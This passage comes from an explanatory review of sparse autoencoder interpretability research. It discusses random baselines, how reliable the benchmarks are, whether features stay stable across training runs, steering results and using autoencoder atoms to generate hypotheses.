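| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the interpretability test, a language model again had to predict an atom's activity from a description of the atom. Its accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

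Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. The headline figures of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes close to full training on every test. With five atoms, even the best baseline makes about a third more probing errors than ordinary training. In the paper's significance tests, ordinary training was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-atom probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each test had only three runs per version, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the methods are equal.

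The "random" baselines are also partly trained. When the atoms are fixed, the encoder can still learn when each one should be active, which is all that the probing and interpretability tests measure. When the atoms can move partly, an atom can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any atom can reach a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is a fair argument against close matches, but 0.6 is still far above the roughly 0.02 that is typical of random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

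The experiment shows that a good score on these tests isn't enough to establish that the atoms are true features. If an autoencoder can score 0.69 on probing with untrained atoms, a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that trained atoms are features. The comparison can't show that the trained atoms are wrong, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend the baselines as a routine check for new designs. TopK needs the check too. It recovered equally common features almost perfectly in synthetic data, but its restricted versions were also competitive on Gemma.

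### How reliable the benchmarks are

Many of these tests come from SAEBench, which researchers use to judge which autoencoders are better. Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by repeating them on the same autoencoder, tracking them during training and comparing them with known features in synthetic data.

Two of the measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the atoms most associated with gender. Chanin built an artificial autoencoder that had the true directions of 4,096 features and always returned their exact strengths. It scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on this measure. When the test removed 500 atoms instead of 10, autoencoders with better atoms tended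 to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

Targeted probe perturbation removes the atoms that matter most for recognizing one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this harms the recognition of others. At the standard setting, its scores did not correlate with the quality of the atoms. When the test removed 500 atoms, scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training made the autoencoder worse.

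Probing was more trustworthy, as its scores in the synthetic data rose with the similarity between atoms and true features, but it didn't distinguish between good autoencoders. For nearly every autoencoder, probes using 16 atoms identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity of atoms to true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version of probing that covers 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable measure overall. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and causal editing scores against known features, because those scores require real text or a real language model.

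When the tests are repeated on the smaller set of datasets, the scores vary enough that two single-atom probing scores, each from one evaluation, must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the comparison with random baselines is slightly smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three runs, but the gap is still weak evidence either way.

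Small design changes were harder still to evaluate. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, three times each. The variants differed by more than the variation between runs on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is popular partly because it is so precise, but it can be precise without measuring whether the atoms are features.

### Whether separate runs find the same atoms

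Retraining an autoencoder from different starting weights also tests the argument. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same atom in another run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two runs on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 atoms each, shared 42% of their atoms. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 atoms each, shared 30%.

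Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run. Some of these unmatched atoms were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A single run therefore misses interpretable atoms that another run would find.

Each run may find true features but a different selection of them. If the selections were random, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would contain a larger share of the full list. Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. Runs could still be selecting from the same true features if they agree on the most common ones and choose almost arbitrarily among a large number of rare ones. Paulo and Belrose themselves conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a universal list of features.

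In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared their individual atoms. They called an atom stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable atoms more often responded to word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable atoms. This pattern describes typical atoms, but the dominant first component can make a few of the most important ones unstable.

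More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable atoms differed between runs, but the main directions they spanned in one run also described the unstable atoms of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run. Atoms for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs divided the plane differently. Similarly, a linear autoencoder can mix its atoms within a fixed subspace.

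In GPT-2, however, the shared region is large. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable atoms spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two regions of that size would overlap considerably even by chance. The toy model shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable atom in GPT-2.

The design of the autoencoder also affects stability:

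| Autoencoder on GPT-2 | Active atoms | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Stability is not a reliable measure of whether a sparse autoencoder has found true features. JumpReLU had fewer unstable atoms than TopK, but it recovered far fewer true features in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

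In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), the number of active atoms mattered much more. On Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, about 64% of atoms recurred in all three runs at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Most atoms were almost never active at k = 256, but only about 16% of the others were stable. With k = 256, a code may use half as many atoms as there are dimensions, so the sparsity limit constrains the code much less.

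Lim and colleagues could also predict stability from a single run. Atoms with close neighbors recurred more often than isolated ones, although they had expected the opposite because every run should have to find the isolated atoms. An atom in a crowded region can match one of several similar atoms by accident, so they compared when the matched atoms were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs, but at most 0.03 for the second-best match. All three studies kept the order of the training data fixed across runs, which probably made the runs more alike.

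### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has no learned features because it has not been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random-weight Pythia models of several sizes. In many settings, the interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models.

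A random network can produce high scores because it still receives real text. Its activations depend on the words it reads, so an atom can respond to a particular word and be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network has learned. The results therefore show that scores can be high for properties of the text alone, not that the descriptions are wrong. For this reason, Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a standard comparison and testing more specifically how abstract an atom is.

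Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable atoms, those that recur between runs, was far lower in a random GPT-2 than in a trained one, although the random network's atoms could still get high interpretability scores. Agreement between runs may not prove that atoms are true features, but it reveals a failure that automated descriptions miss.

### Recovery and causal effects

Sparse autoencoders can still find true features when those features have their own directions and occur often enough. TopK recovered nearly all of the equally common features in synthetic data, and the 80 features outside the shared plane were recoverable in every run. It is unknown how many of a language model's features meet these conditions.

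There is also causal evidence for some atoms in real models. The AxBench benchmark scores steered text for fluency, following the user's instruction and including a chosen concept. In its first evaluation, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the atoms had poor labels. They relabeled atoms for Gemma 2 using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users add tags such as "baseball". They gave an atom a tag if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others.

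With the new labels, steering came close to LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen screened the atoms for their effect on the model's output, kept at most 50 pairs of atoms and tags per site, and chose a separate steering strength for each pair. The result shows that an autoencoder contains some atoms that can change the output as their labels predict, but it provides little evidence about a typical atom.

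Successful steering also doesn't show that the network uses the atom as a unit. Shafran and colleagues steered models by moving activations toward k-means centroids, which represent regions rather than single features. Any direction that overlaps enough with the one the network uses may change the output in the expected way.

### Generating hypotheses without true features

An autoencoder can be useful even if its atoms aren't the network's features. Peng and colleagues distinguish between acting on concepts a researcher already knows and discovering ones the researcher hasn't thought of. Most of the disappointing results concern known concepts. For example, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's codes did no better across 113 tasks than classifiers trained on the original activations. Peng and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information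 than the activation it came from.

The procedure for discovery is different. Suppose researchers want to know which news headlines attract readers. They train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, select atoms that predict the number of clicks, and have a language model describe each one. If a description is "expresses surprise", the researchers can label the headlines for surprise directly and test whether the label predicts clicks, without using the atom again. In work that Peng and colleagues describe, this procedure gave more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counting short phrases or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

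Because the hypothesis is checked directly, the atom that suggested it doesn't have to be accurate. An atom that missed half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector of surprise, but it could still suggest the right hypothesis. A hypothesis based on a misleading description would probably fail the check. Disagreement between runs is also less of a problem here, because a second run may suggest hypotheses that the first one missed.

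Hypotheses about a network need a different check, such as an intervention on its activations. Researchers studying how a language model writes rhyming couplets found an atom for "rabbit" that was active before the model began the line ending in that word. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and they tested the idea by intervening. The intervention is much stronger evidence than the atom's description or the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

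Some interpretability researchers accept most of this but see sparse autoencoders as one unsupervised tool among others, comparable to clustering. On this view, autoencoders are useful for a first look at a model or dataset, but they omit some categories and draw the boundaries of others oddly, so a supervised method usually works better once researchers have a definite hypothesis. It is also unclear whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that require fewer resources, including those that only examine a model's outputs.

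This is a reasonable description of what the evidence supports, but comparing sparse codes with clustering can hide the advantage sparse codes have when features combine. Sparse codes keep some of that advantage even when some atoms are wrong.

Some purposes require more than the weaker claim. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify that the model would never lie. Testing hypotheses can expose misleading atoms, but it can't reveal a feature that has no atom in the autoencoder.
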